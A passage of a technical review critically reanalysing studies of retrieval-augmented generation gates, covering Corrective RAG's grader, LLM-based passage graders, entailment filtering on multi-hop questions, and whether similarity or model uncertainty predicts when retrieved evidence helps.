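Yalavarthi describes the 78.1% as a 26.7-point improvement over plain RAG. But plain RAG's 51.4% is an average over all 1,385 questions, and the 754 accepted questions are probably easier than average. When a search returns a passage that closely matches the question, plain RAG is also likely to find the answer in it. To show a benefit, Yalavarthi would have to report plain RAG's accuracy on the same 754 questions.

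Judging by the overall scores, the benefit on the accepted questions was probably much smaller than 26.7 points. The corrective version got about 42 more questions right overall than plain RAG. If it did at least as well as plain RAG on the other 631 questions, its advantage on the accepted ones was at most 5.5 points.

The 252 questions whose passages were rejected matter most for judging the gate. Phi-3-mini answered 91 of them correctly without passages. To test whether withholding helped, a researcher would have to give the model the discarded passages and see whether it got more or fewer than 91 right. Each 10-percentage-point difference in accuracy on these questions would change overall accuracy by 1.8 points.

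The table also does not show that the model would have done better on the ambiguous questions closed-book. The model scored higher on the rejected questions, but the two groups contain different kinds of question.

Yalavarthi added a Wikipedia search for the ambiguous questions, which found a page for 82.3% of them. Accuracy on these questions rose from 19.3% to 23.0%, a gain of 3.7 points that the paper reports as 4.7. But overall accuracy fell from 54.4% to 53.2%. The search produced 14 more right answers on the 379 ambiguous questions, which should have raised overall accuracy to about 55.4%. The system must therefore have lost about 30 right answers on accepted and rejected questions, where the search, as described, wasn't used. The paper doesn't explain this loss, so it is unclear whether the search helped.

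### When the model has to answer alone

Accuracy varied widely with the kind of question:

| Most common verdict | Question about | Accuracy | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Country | 85.8% | 274 |
| Correct | Sport | 73.0% | 196 |
| Correct | Occupation | 61.2% | 121 |
| Correct | City | 54.3% | 175 |
| Correct | Religion | 5.0% | 40 |
| Ambiguous | Author | 40.2% | 234 |
| Ambiguous | Composer | 32.6% | 46 |
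| Ambiguous | Director | 28.9% | 90 |
| Ambiguous | Genre | 22.3% | 112 |

After a rejection, Phi-3-mini still answered 73% of the country questions and 55% of the sport questions correctly, but none of the questions about authors, composers and directors. Withholding the rejected passages therefore cannot have recovered any correct answers on those last three types, and it lost some if any of the passages were useful.

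The high score on country questions may come more from guessing than from knowledge of obscure places. The example questions in Yan and colleagues' prompts include "In what country is Wilcza Jama, Sokółka County?", where the spelling points to Poland. Another asks which sport the Kiribati men's national basketball team plays, so the question contains its answer. The title of an obscure novel rarely reveals its author. This difference doesn't matter for a gate, since a good guess is as useful as a remembered fact. But a builder can't assume that a model with a high closed-book score on one type of question will do well on another.

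A gate could account for this by using a different threshold for each type of question. It could reject doubtful passages about countries but keep equally doubtful ones about authors, because the model can't answer questions about authors any better without them. Corrective RAG applies the same two thresholds to every question in a dataset.

### What the grader responds to

Yalavarthi examined nine of the grader's decisions, three for each verdict, using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word or word fragment raised or lowered a score. Matching names had the most influence. When the question about Henry Feilden's occupation came with the Wikipedia article on Feilden, "Henry" raised the score by 0.150 and "occupation" by 0.109. With a text about mitochondria instead, "Henry" lowered the score by 0.280. Yalavarthi concludes that the grader mainly checks whether the names in the question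 and passage match, rather than whether the passage answers the question.

Nine cases are too few to establish this, as Yalavarthi acknowledges, but it fits the training data, in which Yan and colleagues labelled a passage from the right article as good whether or not it contained the answer. This could explain why the grader's most common verdict on religion questions was "correct", yet the system answered only 2 of the 40 correctly. An article about a minor politician matches the name in the question but may not mention the politician's religion. A grader that relies on names would presumably also accept the Gerhardt passage from the soap-opera example.

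The grader can also reject good evidence. For "Who directed Titanic?", it gave a low score to a passage containing the correct answer, and the fragment "Titan" in the question lowered the score by 0.459. Yalavarthi suggests that film titles were too rare in the training data. PopQA does include them, however, since 90 of the test questions ask about directors.

On ARC-Challenge, the grader's verdict was "ambiguous" for 88.3% of the questions, so the verdicts gave the system very little information. Science questions often contain no person or place to match, and the grader had been trained only on PopQA. Phi-3-mini's accuracy stayed high anyway, which Yalavarthi attributes to the model's knowledge of science.

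Part of the 88.3% may be due to the thresholds, because Yalavarthi kept the PopQA values. Yan and colleagues used 0.5 and −0.91 for ARC, so their system would have rejected all the passages for a question if the best one scored −0.95, while the reproduction treated them as ambiguous. The grader was trained to score bad passages −1, so many scores may lie in the narrow range where the two systems differ. Yan and colleagues needed a third pair of thresholds, 0.95 and −0.91, for writing biographies. Anyone who uses the grader on a new subject therefore has to set new thresholds using labelled examples from that subject.

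Labels based on which article a passage comes from can also be wrong because other passages may contain the answer. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) studied search results for a set of conversations and selected the results with no gold passage. A language model judged that 28% of these results still contained the answer when they came from the weakest of four retrievers, and 72% when they came from the strongest. A grader trained to reject everything except the gold passages would learn to reject some useful evidence, and scoring it against the same labels would count those rejections as correct.

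### Language models as graders

Most of the newer systems use a general-purpose language model to grade the passages, which avoids training a separate grader. The number of good passages they discard depends heavily on how strict the grading instructions are.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, measured false rejections directly. They ran each question twice, once with a complete index of Wikipedia passages and once after deleting every passage that contained the answer. A strict language-model grader removed the passages it rejected, and if none remained, the search tool reported that it had found nothing reliable. With Qwen3-8B as the answering model, the results were:

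| Dataset | Refused when the answer was missing | Refused when the answer was available |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 61% | 28% |
| HotpotQA | 71% | 36% |

The grader refused about twice as often when the answer was missing as when it was available. In the invented example from the theory section, a gate had to withhold bad evidence at 4.7 times the rate it withheld good evidence to break even.

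How much harm a false refusal does depends on what the model does next. In a separate test, the tool refused only when the answer was missing. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 then declined to answer 84% of the time on average, so a mistaken refusal would usually leave the question unanswered. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 declined only about 3% of the time. They answered from memory instead, without being told to, and were right on 39% of the questions.

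Kochergin and Konovalov found a similar rate of false rejection when they showed passages one at a time to phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, and asked whether each one supported the core of the reference answer. The model answered "yes" for 59% of the passages that human annotators had marked as gold and for 8% of those they had rejected. A gate that required a "yes" would therefore have discarded 41% of the gold passages. Some of these may support only part of an answer, for which phi-4 could reply "partial". But phi-4 had the reference answer to compare with, which a grader in live use would not have.

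Grading passages one at a time is especially risky on multi-hop questions. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a grader that accepted only fully relevant passages rejected 13 or 14 of every 15 on these questions, including evidence the model needed.

METEORA, a system for legal, financial and academic documents presented in *Ranking Free RAG* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025), has a much more lenient check. The system first has a Llama model with 8 billion parameters write down what kind of evidence would answer the question, then selects passages that match. The same model checks the selected passages. It is told to assume that each passage is valid and to flag one only if it is more than 90% confident that the passage contradicts established facts, contradicts passages it has already checked or fails to meet the written criteria.

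This check removed little gold evidence. On average across six datasets, 94% of the gold evidence reached the model without the check and 93% with it. The largest loss was 3 points, on long merger agreements. In a timing test, the check also shortened the prompt by about a third, from 18,700 to 12,200 tokens, so most of what it removed was evidently not gold evidence.

The check was less good at finding planted falsehoods, which was its main purpose. Saxena and colleagues inserted misleading text into the documents for 30% of the questions. With 256-token passages, the check caught between 38% and 72% of the planted passages on five datasets. Only 24% to 60% of the passages it flagged were planted, so on some datasets most flags were false alarms. They acknowledge that the check may reject valid information. But it kept a high share of the gold evidence, which suggests that most false alarms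 fell on passages the model didn't need.

*BELIEFRAG* tests whether removing weak passages helps if nothing replaces them. Its verifier, which also produces the support score described in the first section, lists passages that are off-topic, redundant or misleading. The system removes them, rewrites the query and searches again. On multi-hop questions with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the full system answered 68.0% correctly. When it removed weak passages without searching for replacements, accuracy was 63.0%, the same as with no corrections, so all of the gain came from the new evidence.

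The same paper compares a simplified Corrective RAG, which removes poor passages and searches again, with two systems that remove nothing. The first two columns of scores report F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column covers only the three multi-hop datasets.

| System | Average F1, six datasets | F1 on TriviaQA | Supporting facts retained |
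|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.407 | 0.766 | – |
| One search | 0.514 | 0.681 | 86.2% |
| Repeated searches | 0.555 | 0.750 | 89.4% |
| Corrective RAG, simplified | 0.553 | 0.709 | 85.8% |
| BELIEFRAG | 0.572 | 0.716 | 86.5% |

The simplified Corrective RAG scored almost the same as repeated searching while processing about a fifth fewer tokens. It also kept slightly fewer of the supporting facts than a single search did, even though it could search again. It probably discarded about as much good evidence as its extra searches found. These differences are small, and each dataset had only 100 questions.

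On TriviaQA, gpt-oss-120b did better without retrieval than with any of the retrieval systems. Both correcting systems respond to bad evidence by searching for more evidence, and neither has a step that discards all the passages and has the model answer without them. On a dataset like TriviaQA, where the model already knows most of the answers, that step might have raised accuracy more than another search.

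## Questions that need several passages: how gates discard correct evidence

One question in HotpotQA asks what government position "the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer in Kiss and Tell" held. A model that relies on retrieved text needs two passages to answer it. One describes *Kiss and Tell*, a 1945 comedy starring Shirley Temple as Corliss Archer. The other is a biography of Temple, who later served as Chief of Protocol of the United States.

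A gate that checks whether each passage supports the answer on its own should reject both the film passage, which mentions no government post, and Temple's biography, which doesn't establish that she played Corliss Archer. The biography contains the answer, but it seems less relevant because the question names the film and the character and never mentions Temple. A gate that keeps only the passage that seems more relevant will therefore discard the biography.

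Yoran and colleagues' gate removed two-thirds of the benefit of retrieval on 2WikiMQA, but it discarded whole chains of reasoning at once. In *Verification Without Sufficiency*, Kumar tested the more common design, which scores each passage separately and drops the ones that fail.

### Half the evidence at a time

Kumar measured how well an entailment score separates gold passages from distractors. On SQuAD, where a single passage answers each question, the AUC was 0.951 with the correct answer supplied and 0.927 without it. On multi-hop questions, the score was close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.643 on HotpotQA, 0.523 on 2WikiMQA and 0.560 on MuSiQue, which chains simple questions into longer ones of two to four steps. Supplying the correct answer never raised the AUC above 0.67. Even at the loosest threshold, the entailment test rejected about 84% of the gold passages that contained the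 answer.

The same entailment model did much better when given all the evidence. Joining both gold passages into one text raised the AUC from 0.664 to 0.881.

The scores also favoured passages about whatever the question named. Embedding similarity, which Kumar also tested, identified those passages with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97 but was unreliable on the passages needed for later steps. This bias grew with the number of steps. It disappeared on comparison questions such as "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?", which name both of the people they ask about. Changing the retriever, the threshold or the wording of the hypothesis didn't remove the problem.

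The contrast with SQuAD is probably overstated. Every gold passage in SQuAD contains the answer, whereas an ordinary search may return passages that don't. Kumar expects the figure for ordinary single-passage questions to fall between 0.664 and 0.951. The entailment scores also all come from one family of models.

Some systems that score passages one at a time find most of the evidence for multi-hop questions, so Kumar's conclusion that this approach cannot work for them is too strong. *DualView* (2026) presents a reranker for multi-hop questions that placed 99.4% of the gold passages in its top four on MuSiQue. Without the part that compares passages with one another, it still placed 95.9% there, although the share of questions with every gold passage in the top four fell from 97.8% to 87.1%.

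Unlike the reranker in *DualView*, a standard reranker tested in *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) performed badly. It pushed the passage for the last step out of the top ten on most questions. The success rate fell from 78.8% to 9.1%, though on only 66 questions, which the researchers had selected for another purpose.

The biography of Temple can pass a reranker's relevance check if the scorer is good enough, but it should always fail an entailment test.

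### What the gate did to the answers

Kumar then compared seven ways of choosing which of the passages to give Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The retriever supplied five passages per question. The test used 500 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA, and 259 two-step questions from MuSiQue. The table gives exact match, the percentage of answers that match the reference answer word for word.

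| Passages given to the model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passages only (oracle) | 55.0 | 42.2 | 40.9 |
| Top two from a reranker | 47.8 | 34.2 | 17.8 |
| All five, no filtering | 47.0 | 34.0 | 20.9 |
| Top passage and its best partner | 45.8 | 32.6 | 14.3 |
| Best-scoring pair | 44.4 | 32.4 | 13.5 |
| Top two from the retriever | 40.8 | 34.6 | 17.0 |
| Passages that pass the gate | 33.6 | 27.8 | 9.7 |

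The gate scored lowest on all three datasets. Compared with no filtering, it scored 13.4 points lower on HotpotQA, 6.2 lower on 2WikiMQA and 11.2 lower on MuSiQue, and all three differences are statistically significant. On HotpotQA, the gated system correctly answered 31 questions that the unfiltered system got wrong, but it missed 98 that the unfiltered system got right, or about three for each one it gained.

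This happened even though the gate removed most of the distractors. It let through an average of 1.2 passages per question. On HotpotQA, those included 46% of the gold passages, compared with 92% for the five unfiltered passages, so the gate discarded half of the correct evidence that the search had found. Since each HotpotQA question has two gold passages, these figures imply that the gate also withheld roughly nine in ten distractors. If each question needed only one passage, keeping half of the gold passages would still leave half of the questions with all their evidence. But when questions need two passages and the gate tends to keep one and discard the other, nearly every question can end up with only half of its evidence.

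None of the seven systems answered without passages, so the trial doesn't show what a closed-book fall-back would have recovered. The trial also gives the gate one score for all the questions, whether or not any passage passed. An average of 1.2 passages remained, so many of the answers must have come from partial evidence. The losses therefore measure the harm of deleting some of the passages, not of deleting all of them and starting again with a fresh prompt.

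The oracle beat no filtering by 8.0, 8.2 and 20.1 points. Part of this gain comes from better searching, because the oracle received every gold passage, including those the retriever had missed. Kumar nevertheless treats the whole gain as available from better selection. On MuSiQue, only 74% of the gold passages were among the five retrieved, and no gate can restore the rest.

None of the practical systems performed significantly better than giving the model all five passages. With so few passages, a builder could leave out the gate.

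*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found that answers to scientific questions were less accurate when more of the necessary steps were missing. It grouped answers by the share of steps that the retrieved text or the model's partial answers touched on, and by how many sentences in the partial answers the text supported. When the text supported few sentences, accuracy was 30.6% if less than 80% of the steps were covered and 66.7% if more were. When it supported most sentences, accuracy was 66.5% and 85.9%, respectively. Poorly supported answers with high coverage were therefore right about as often as well-supported answers with low coverage. The questions with low coverage may also have been harder, which would exaggerate the effect of missing steps.

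### Larger models lost more, up to a point

Kumar repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The next table shows how many points of exact match the gate scored below the best of the other practical systems. The reranker was the best of these on HotpotQA with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the loss is 14.2 points here instead of 13.4.

| Dataset | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
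|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 4.6 | 14.2 | 19.4 |
| 2WikiMQA | 0.0 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| MuSiQue | 1.9 | 11.2 | 8.1 |

The smallest model answered only 10.8% of the HotpotQA questions correctly when it had both gold passages, so withholding one had little effect. A more capable model can combine two passages, and withholding one makes it miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

The abstract claims more than these results support. It says the gate was significantly worse than no filtering "in every cell", meaning every combination of dataset, model size and prompt. But a table caption says the gate came last in all cells but one, and the text adds that the differences among the seven systems at 0.5 billion parameters are too small to tell them apart. The gate's penalty on MuSiQue also shrank between the two larger models, so Kumar's finding that the penalty grows with capability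 holds clearly on only two of the three datasets.

This trend may not continue to much larger models. Across the small Qwen models, skill at using evidence seems to have improved faster than knowledge. A false rejection does less harm when the model can answer without the evidence. A large model may already know who played Corliss Archer and need only the biography, or it may know the whole answer.

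Results from a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, fit this explanation. In *AdaGATE*, Guo, Wang and Wang (2026) gave the model 200 HotpotQA questions with passages chosen in several ways, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

| System | Share of gold passages given to the model | Share of given passages that were gold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG, top three passages | 66.5% | 55.9% | 58.5% |
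| Self-RAG | 50.0% | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| SEAL-RAG, up to three repair rounds | 42.0% | 80.8% | 68.5% |
| AdaGATE, up to three repair rounds | 74.5% | 54.9% | 64.5% |
| Adaptive-k | 82.0% | 27.8% | 69.0% |

Self-RAG grades each passage, and it sometimes rejected all of them, leaving the model with none. It gave the model fewer gold passages than basic RAG did, yet its accuracy was 2 points higher. That gap is only four questions, too few to show that the rejections helped, but they don't appear to have done harm.

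SEAL-RAG searches again for missing facts, but it passed an average of one passage to the answering model because its software prompts a language model to choose as few subjects as possible. Its accuracy was almost the same as that of Adaptive-k, which passed an average of 8.6. On the question about Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood, SEAL-RAG discarded the passage on Wood, but the model still correctly answered that both were American. Guo and colleagues note that losing a passage this way matters little on simple comparisons but more when one fact leads to the next. Their results don't separate the two kinds of question, so it is unclear how much gpt-4o-mini relied on its own knowledge to fill the gaps.

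### "I don't know" with the evidence in hand

AdaGATE, the system Guo and colleagues built, selects passages to fill gaps in the evidence rather than checking whether each one supports the answer by itself. A language model lists the facts found so far and those still missing. The system searches for the missing facts and scores each passage on several counts, including whether it fills a gap, adds something new or repeats what the system already has. It then swaps weaker passages for stronger ones.

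A passage like the biography of Temple can score well under this method, because "the government position Temple held" becomes a missing fact once the system has read about the film. AdaGATE passed on more of the gold passages than basic RAG with about the same amount of text, and it was more accurate on the ordinary passages. When Guo and colleagues mixed in scrambled and unrelated text, AdaGATE's accuracy was 54.0% to 57.5%, depending on the number of repair rounds, compared with 59.5% for basic RAG.

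AdaGATE could also decline to answer when it had enough evidence. One question was "Which other Mexican F1 driver held the podium besides Sergio Pérez?" AdaGATE gave the model three passages, including both gold passages, and the model answered "I don't know". SEAL-RAG gave the same model one passage and got the right answer, Pedro Rodríguez. Guo and colleagues attribute this to AdaGATE's strict check for missing facts, which found no explicit statement that Rodríguez had reached the podium. They list this over-abstention as a limitation and suggest adjusting the check's strictness to the type of question.

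The check may not be the only cause of the refusal. In the published logs, SEAL-RAG's check also ended by rating the evidence insufficient, and both systems then passed their evidence to the answering model. The refusal may therefore have come from how gpt-4o-mini processed the longer text. Either way, a closed-book fallback would have given the model a chance to name Rodríguez.

### Faithful answers to half the question

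A gate that discards part of the evidence can look successful if researchers measure only faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the supplied passages support. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, whose judge rejected 13 or 14 of every 15 passages on multi-hop questions, gives the example "In what part of Florida is Tom Denney's birthplace located?" One passage said that Denney came from Coral Springs. Another said that Coral Springs is in southeast Florida but didn't mention Denney.

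The judge, a language model, rated each passage relevant, partially relevant or not relevant, without seeing the others. Only passages rated relevant could pass. The judge rated the passage on Denney partially relevant and the one on Coral Springs not relevant. When no passage passes, the system keeps one anyway, so it kept the passage on Denney and answered that Denney was born in Coral Springs, Florida. That answer scored 1.0 for faithfulness because the remaining passage supported it. It scored zero for exact match because it left out which part of Florida.

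The researchers credit their most heavily checked configuration with raising the lowest faithfulness score on any question to 0.812, compared with 0.750 for a lighter one. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because each minimum is the score of a single question out of 76 and the simplest configuration reached 0.800. An earlier configuration that also filtered aggressively had the lowest minimum, 0.667. The researchers think this may be because a model with too little text makes unsupported claims. The figures come from old logs, and the researchers decline to draw causal conclusions from them.

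Heavier checking may reduce the number of correct answers. Exact match was 10.1% with the heavily checked configuration and 16.3% with a simpler one. But the two also differed in how they searched and shortened the passages, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the judge.

In a closer comparison, the researchers switched on and off two checks that look for unsupported claims and poor answers in the finished answer and can trigger another round of filtering. With both checks off, faithfulness was slightly higher than with both on (0.905 versus 0.894), but exact match was lower (9.3% versus 18.6%). The test had 43 questions, so the exact-match scores represent 4 and 8 right answers, which is too few to decide whether the checks help.

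### Checking a passage against its own part of the question

Kumar proposes running the entailment test on sub-questions instead of the original question. The Corliss Archer question breaks into two: who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, and what government position did Shirley Temple hold? The biography alone doesn't support an answer to the original question, but it fully supports an answer to the second sub-question.

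MuSiQue includes such sub-questions, each labeled with the passage that answers it. Kumar used them to test, on 500 questions with 9,997 passages, whether an entailment score could find the passage for a later step.

| What the entailment test asked about | AUC |
|---|---|
| The original question | 0.546 |
| Sub-questions from Qwen2.5-7B, given only the question | 0.533 |
| Sub-questions from Qwen2.5-7B, given the question and the top passage | 0.637 |
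| MuSiQue's own sub-question | 0.840 |
| MuSiQue's own sub-question and its correct answer | 0.936 |

With MuSiQue's sub-questions, the same entailment model improved from near chance to fairly good. The number of steps also mattered much less, with an AUC of 0.848 for two steps, 0.849 for three and 0.804 for four. Kumar reports an overall improvement of 0.355, but the two AUCs differ by 0.294. The smaller figure is consistent with Kumar's statement that Qwen2.5-7B achieved 31% of the possible gain.

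A live system has to write its own sub-questions, so the results with follow-up questions written by Qwen2.5-7B are more practical. The model can't write "What government position did Shirley Temple hold?" until it is given the fact that Temple played the part, which probably explains why its questions did no better than the original when it wrote them without any passages. Giving it the top passage helped only if that passage was gold, and otherwise the AUC fell back to 0.546. The improvement was also limited to two-step questions, where the AUC was 0.710, compared with about 0.56 for three and four steps. Kumar had asked the model for only one follow-up question, and suggests writing them one at a time as the evidence comes in.

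Some retrieval systems already work in this order. *BridgeRAG* (2026) finds a first passage and then scores every other candidate in relation to it. In its main example, a first passage about Arnold Schwarzenegger allows a language model to pick the one on Maria Shriver as the next step. Kumar tested a similar method, listed in the results above as "top passage and its best partner", which fixes the passage most like the question and tests each of the others joined to it. This method kept more gold passages than the gate did, but on MuSiQue it was still significantly worse than no filtering. The fixed passage was gold only 77.8% of the time on MuSiQue, compared with 92.0% on HotpotQA and 96.8% on 2WikiMQA.

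Kumar did not test sub-question checking end to end, so there is no evidence yet that it improves answers. Kumar writes that nobody appears to be using sub-questions for verification, but Yoran and colleagues' 2023 gate came close. That gate discarded the whole chain when a test failed, and a builder who adopts sub-question checking would need a less drastic response.

One such response is to add evidence when a check fails. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) trains a classifier to flag steps that lack the fact they need. In one version of its system, when a step is flagged, the system rewords the sub-question and adds three passages to those already found. A false alarm causes an extra search and a longer prompt, but the model keeps the biography of Temple. However, the method can't remove a misleading passage, so it lacks the protection a gate is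 meant to provide.

A better AUC may not be enough for a gate that removes passages. When Kumar scored passages in pairs, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.811, but the highest-scoring pair contained both gold passages only 44.4% of the time. It contained at least one of them 92.2% of the time, so when the gate failed, it again usually kept half of the evidence. Answers based on that pair were no better than answers based on unfiltered passages on HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA, and 7.3 points worse on MuSiQue.

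## Tests of whether any score can tell when evidence will help

A gate needs to predict whether showing the passages to a model will improve its answer. The AUCs in the previous section measure how well a score picks out gold passages, which is only a proxy for this. Scores that are fairly good at finding relevant passages are much worse at predicting improvement.

### Relevant passages and useful passages

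*LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines the usefulness of a passage as the accuracy of a model's answer with the passage minus its accuracy without it. Unlike relevance, which depends only on the question and the passage, usefulness also depends on the model. An article that names Steve Burton as Jason on *General Hospital* is useful only to a model that can't name him without it.

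A relevant passage can even do harm. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) gives the example "Who won the most MVP awards in the NBA?" With no passages, the model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. It got the question wrong when given a passage known to be relevant, which mentions a player who won "the award a record six times" but doesn't name him.

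Tian and colleagues compared five scores that search researchers use to estimate how well a search went with the change in answer quality when Llama-3-8B read the top two passages. They used 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.20, depending on the score and the search method. Combining the scores with measures of the passages' readability and of how predictable they were to the model raised the correlation to at most 0.24, and adding the model's confidence in its finished answer raised it to 0.26.

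Similar combinations predicted the quality of the answer itself better, with correlations of up to 0.40. A score can predict answer quality partly by identifying easy questions, which the model gets right with or without passages, but this doesn't help a gate. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) trains a predictor with a related weakness. Its target combines whether the model answers correctly when given the passage and how far the passage supports the answer. Neither part involves the closed-book answer, so a passage can count as useful even if the model would have been right without it.

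### A medical assistant that did better without its guidelines

*MAM-AI*, by Ren Yi, describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on an Android device without an internet connection. The assistant retrieves three passages from 87 clinical guidelines, and Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, writes the answer. It is a research prototype, not in clinical use. A planned field test did not go ahead, so all the results come from benchmark questions graded by language models.

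The main test used 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, each with a list of key facts from an expert answer. Key-fact recall is the share of those facts that the assistant's answer contains, with half credit for partial mentions. Recall was 0.328 without retrieval and 0.279 with it. Replacing an older embedding model with the current one raised the relevant share of retrieved passages from 27% to 40%, but recall only from 0.268 to 0.279.

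A gate that fell back on the closed-book answer therefore looked promising. To test whether one could work, Ren Yi took the 20 passages nearest to each question and compared their similarity scores with relevance grades from 0 to 6 that a large language model had assigned. The scores separated passages graded 3 or higher from the rest with an AUC of 0.72. A rule based on how far the top passage stood out from the others had an AUC of only 0.57.

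The next table uses a stricter standard, a grade of 5 or 6, which about one in five passages met. The last column is derived from the others.

| Similarity cut-off | Passages kept | Good passages kept | Share of kept passages that were good | Bad passages withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 90% | 26% | 35% |
| 0.55 | 36% | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| 0.60 | 11% | 24% | 41% | 92% |

Ren Yi concludes that every cut-off either keeps bad text or throws away good text. A gate can still help while discarding many good passages if bad ones outnumber them four to one. With the invented accuracies from the theory section and good evidence for one question in five, the two stricter cut-offs would raise accuracy by 8.3 and 8.6 points. That is only 0.3 and 0.6 points more than the simplest remedy, turning retrieval off altogether, which would raise it by 8.0 points.

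This calculation assumes that relevant passages help the model and irrelevant ones harm it. A more direct test, on 300 questions, checked whether similarity predicted the effect on the answer. The AUC for separating helped answers from harmed ones was 0.50, no better than guessing. An oracle gate would have raised recall from 0.297 to 0.354, so choosing when to use the evidence could have helped, but the similarity score was no guide to that choice.

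Ren Yi ran this test on an earlier model, Gemma 3n, with an earlier prompt, and did not repeat it on the current version. The paper therefore treats the numbers as illustrative of that set-up. It suggests that a usable signal would have to come from the answering model, such as its confidence or the consistency of its repeated answers, but does not test any such signal.

Similarity scores can fail to distinguish a passage about a condition from one about treating it. Two queries described the same pregnant patient, one with "severe nausea" and the other with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical name for severe vomiting in pregnancy. The first query retrieved a guideline's section on management, and the assistant named specific drugs. The second retrieved the same guideline's definition section and a student exercise, and the assistant said only that "an antiemetic" would be given.

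A similarity gate did work in *MedFabric* (2026), which tests detectors of fabricated words in medical text. Correct passages had an average similarity of 0.37 to the question, and wrong ones 0.03. Of the cases that passed the gate, 99% had the correct evidence, and the detector's F1 score on them was 74.2, compared with 61.0 on all cases without a gate. But the wrong passages in that test barely resembled the question, and a search engine's mistakes are much harder to catch this way because it selects passages for that resemblance.

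### Why stronger models lose more

In *MAM-AI*, retrieval harmed larger models more. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with grading criteria from physicians, retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. The best models scored about 0.27 without retrieval, so a loss of 0.10 is substantial. Ren Yi's explanation is that a large model can already answer most of the questions, so a passage adds little new information and some distraction.

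In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) found a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions. They gave two Qwen3 models the top five passages from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. All figures are percentages of the roughly 2,000 questions in each dataset.

| Dataset and model | Right without passages | Right with five passages | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
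| TriviaQA, 8 billion parameters | 54.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 |
| TriviaQA, 32 billion | 68.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Natural Questions, 8 billion | 23.7 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
| Natural Questions, 32 billion | 34.8 | 34.6 | 12.3 | 12.5 |

The larger model had more right answers to lose, but the passages misled both models at about the same rate. On TriviaQA, they turned 24% of the smaller model's right answers wrong and 23% of the larger model's. On Natural Questions, the figures were 35% and 36%.

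Search quality mattered more than model size. When the passages came from small pools that usually contained the answer, the smaller model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 54.1% to 84.1%.

A passage can also be worth showing for reasons other than accuracy. Ren Yi kept retrieval in the assistant despite its drawbacks because a midwife can check a cited answer against the guideline. She can't do that when a gate withholds the evidence and the model answers closed-book.

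### Uncertainty before the search

The model's own uncertainty is the obvious alternative to similarity. Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, use it in a method called TARG, which decides whether to retrieve at all. It needs no training and works as follows:

1. The model writes the first 20 tokens of an answer with no passages.
2. At each token, the system takes the gap between the raw scores of the two likeliest candidates and converts it to exp(−gap/3). A gap of 0 gives 1, and a gap of 9 gives 0.05.
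3. The system averages these values. If the average exceeds a threshold, it retrieves five passages and the model answers with them. Otherwise the model answers alone.

Two other versions measure how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, or how much five randomly sampled drafts disagree.

Wang and colleagues report that TARG beats both always retrieving and never retrieving. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 67.6% on TriviaQA with retrieval on every question, 80.8% without retrieval and 83.8% with TARG. But TARG retrieved passages for only 0.1% of the questions in that run, so retrieval can account for at most 0.1 of the 3.0 points gained over never retrieving. The rest must come from some other difference between the runs, so the gain is not evidence that TARG identified the questions on which retrieval helps.

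In a separate, more informative analysis, the researchers checked for each question whether retrieval would have turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, and whether the model was uncertain enough for TARG to retrieve. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all questions, and the last is calculated from the first two.

| Model and dataset | Would help, but TARG skips it | Would help, and TARG retrieves | Would harm, and TARG retrieves | Share of useful retrieval skipped |
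|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 1.4 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.6 | 2.6 | 15.2 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 0.4 | 9.8 | 20.0 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 5.4 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 1.2 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 14% |

With Llama, TARG would skip useful retrieval on 1.4%, 0.6% and 0.4% of questions. These figures are low partly because retrieval helped on few questions. With Qwen, TARG would skip well over half of the useful retrieval on two of the three datasets.

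In Wang and colleagues' figures for Llama, retrieval on the uncertain questions harmed more answers than it helped, so a gate that retrieved only when the model was uncertain would score 4.4 to 12.6 points below one that never retrieved. This contradicts TARG's assumption that retrieval helps on average when the model is uncertain, although Wang and colleagues present the analysis as support for it.

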